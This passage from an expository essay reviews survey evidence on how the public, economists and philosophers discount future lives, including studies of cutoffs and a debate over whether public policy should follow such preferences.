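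Optimism about technology therefore accounts for only part of the discounting. The remaining 2.7 percent doesn't reflect pure time preference alone, because the sample still included people who doubted that the later programme would work, and people who half expected a cure but switched to the later programme once it saved enough lives.

Family ties also seem to have affected the answers. Having a child under 18 at home raised a respondent's discount rate by 1.45 percentage points for delays of 25 years or more. It made no clear difference for delays of 5 or 10 years. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are young, and in 25 years those children will be adults. Older people also discounted more, perhaps because they were less likely to benefit from the later programme. But the 40 percent of national survey respondents who said they had considered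 the effects on themselves or their families were no more likely than others to choose the present programme.

### Changing the question

The preference for earlier lives can disappear when people are asked a different question. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes an American study that Shane Frederick, a researcher on decision-making, published in 2003. Frederick asked people to choose between two programmes that would each save 300 lives. The first would save all 300 in the respondent's own generation. The second would save 100 in each of three generations: the respondent's own, their children's and their grandchildren's. Eighty percent chose the second programme.

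Somebody who just added up lives would be indifferent between these programmes, and even a slight discount on later lives would lead them to choose the first. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the discount rates in the earlier surveys. But it doesn't show that people give every generation equal weight, because they may dislike leaving two generations with nothing and might have been happy with a split of 120, 100 and 80. Mentioning children and grandchildren also prompts people to think of their own families, whereas the earlier surveys asked about strangers.

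Frederick put different versions of the question to 401 people in all. The implied discount rate varied widely, partly because only some versions brought uncertainty to mind, and many versions showed no preference for the present generation. *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time* (Guyse, Keller and Huynh, 2020) also limits its summary of the evidence for discounting lives to studies that compare the present with a single later date.

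Graham and colleagues put a similar choice to nearly 10,000 British adults. Some considered health policies that would save lives, and others considered policies to protect homes and businesses from floods. Each person chose among three policies that distributed the benefits differently across their own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. For both lives and floods, only a minority chose the policy that did most for their own generation. The sample was representative, but the survey covered only three overlapping generations, so it doesn't measure how much people care about anyone living in 200 years.

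All these choices were hypothetical. Freitas-Groff and Makkar (2024), in *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity*, registered an experiment in which respondents decide how many meals for homeless people and how much clean water the researchers will actually donate now or in twenty years. Respondents also make choices for themselves, for comparison. Real donations give people a reason to answer carefully, but a respondent who doubts that the later donation will arrive would still look impatient.

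### Economists and philosophers

Experts on discounting should be better at separating pure time preference from risk and wealth. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues contacted 627 economists who had published on the subject and asked what they would recommend to an international organisation planning more than a century ahead. For *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues asked 46 philosophers the same questions.

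| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a rate of pure time preference | 180 | 14 |
| Median pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Weight on welfare in 100 years at that rate | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Median η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Median discount rate for money | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Under both medians, people a century from now get far more weight than the 1/44 that the American public gave them. But the economists disagreed widely. Their most common answer was zero, and 38 percent chose a rate between 0 and 0.1 percent, but the mean was 1.1 percent and the highest answer was 8 percent. At 8 percent, one life now would count as much as about 2,200 lives a century from now.

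The philosophers' median is based on only 14 answers, a few of them much higher than the rest. Another 15 philosophers replied without giving a rate of pure time preference. Nesje and colleagues report that philosophers were reluctant to reduce the ethics of future generations to a few parameters, so the median may leave out those who most object to discounting.

Even the experts gave the same parameter different meanings in their comments. One economist thought pure time preference should be about 0.2 percent to reflect the risk of catastrophe, which makes it a hazard rate. One philosopher considered it acceptable to favour people who are "nearer and dearer". Another rejected pure time preference altogether, arguing that time has no moral significance in itself.

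Philosophers and economists agreed much more closely on the discount rate for money, which averaged 2.27 percent in both groups. Nesje and colleagues also entered each profession's median pure time preference and η into a model of the economy and the climate, and the recommended policies were almost identical. Both limited warming to about 1.4°C by 2100. The estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $219 with the philosophers' figures and $227 with the economists'. The philosophers gave later people more weight, but their higher η reduced the value of extra money to later people if they are richer, and the two differences roughly cancelled out.

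People who agree on climate policy may still disagree about whether later people matter less. If all the experts had answered zero, that would be a reason to take the view seriously, but anyone who doubted it would still need to examine the arguments.

### Looking for people with a cutoff

The expert surveys couldn't detect a cutoff, because respondents had to give a single percentage. An economist who wanted to give everyone full weight for 200 years and no weight afterwards could have said so only in the comments.

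Cropper and colleagues wanted to know whether some people disregard all lives after a certain date. The most suggestive evidence comes from their survey in the Washington area. The share of people choosing the present programme stayed at about 44 percent when the number of people the later programme would save in fifty years rose from 1,000 to 15,000. People with a horizon shorter than fifty years would answer like this, since they would choose the present programme however many people the later one saved.

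The share who refused very large numbers of later lives also rose with the delay, from 18 percent at five years to 47 percent at a century, as it would if people had horizons of different lengths. But horizons alone can't explain the answers. If only the 18 percent had horizons shorter than five years, the other 82 percent would have counted a life in five years fully and preferred saving two people then to one now. The median respondent instead required 2.3 people saved in five years to match one saved now.

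Many of the people who refused may not have had a cutoff. Some expected better technology to save the later people too, and others may have thought of both 1,000 and 15,000 as just a large number.

A better survey would change only the date. Interviewers could use the earlier example of two strangers who will die in years 49 and 51, stipulate that nobody will find a cure, and then repeat the question with other pairs of dates. Someone with a cutoff at year 50 would strongly prefer to save the person who would die in year 49 over the one who would die in year 51, but would be indifferent between deaths in years 39 and 41. The interviewers would have to ask the same people again some years later to tell whether the cutoff is fixed or moves.

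### Whether policy should follow public preferences

Some economists hold that public discount rates should reflect people's actual preferences. A government spends its citizens' money on their behalf, so on this view it shouldn't replace their priorities with a philosopher's. In the early 1960s the economist Stephen Marglin called overriding people's preferences in this way authoritarian.

American officials and judges have argued over whether to discount lives. *Discounting Human Lives*, a 1992 Resources for the Future article by Cropper and Portney for the general public, reports that in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned the EPA's rules on asbestos products, partly because the agency had discounted the rules' costs but not the lives they would save. Cropper and colleagues found it comforting that the public seemed to agree with discounting future lives.

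Eighty percent of the economists whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed thought that both justice towards future generations and expected returns on investments should influence the discount rate for money, and on average they gave justice 61.5 percent of the weight. An economist who relied only on returns would typically recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice.

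People's choices between money now and money later don't show how much they care about strangers who live later, because both sums go to the same person. A government that wanted to follow public views about later generations would have to rely on surveys about other people's lives, and decide which questions to use, because different questions get very different answers.

A government can follow people's values without accepting their factual beliefs. Suppose a voter wants to save 100 people now instead of 200 in 25 years, but only because she expects a cure by then. If the government's scientists have good evidence that no cure is coming, her values favour saving the 200. To follow only people's values, the government would have to remove the effect of such beliefs from the measured discount rate, and nobody knows how much would be left.

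Any preference for earlier lives that remained would be pure time preference. The political philosopher Robert Goodin saw no more reason for public policy to copy this preference than to copy people's difficulty in thinking about large numbers. Marglin's supporters can fairly answer that Goodin assumes the preference is a mistake when it might be a value. They find it harder to explain whose preferences should count, because surveys of adults leave out young children and everyone not yet born, who would bear most of the harm that a fifty-year cutoff ignores. Parfit's reply to the argument from democracy, that a majority's right to decide doesn't make its decision correct, also applies here.

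Following the American surveys exactly would not justify a fifty-year cutoff. In the Washington survey, about 56 percent of people chose to save lives fifty years from now when the number was large enough, and the median respondent in Maryland still gave some weight to a life a century from now.
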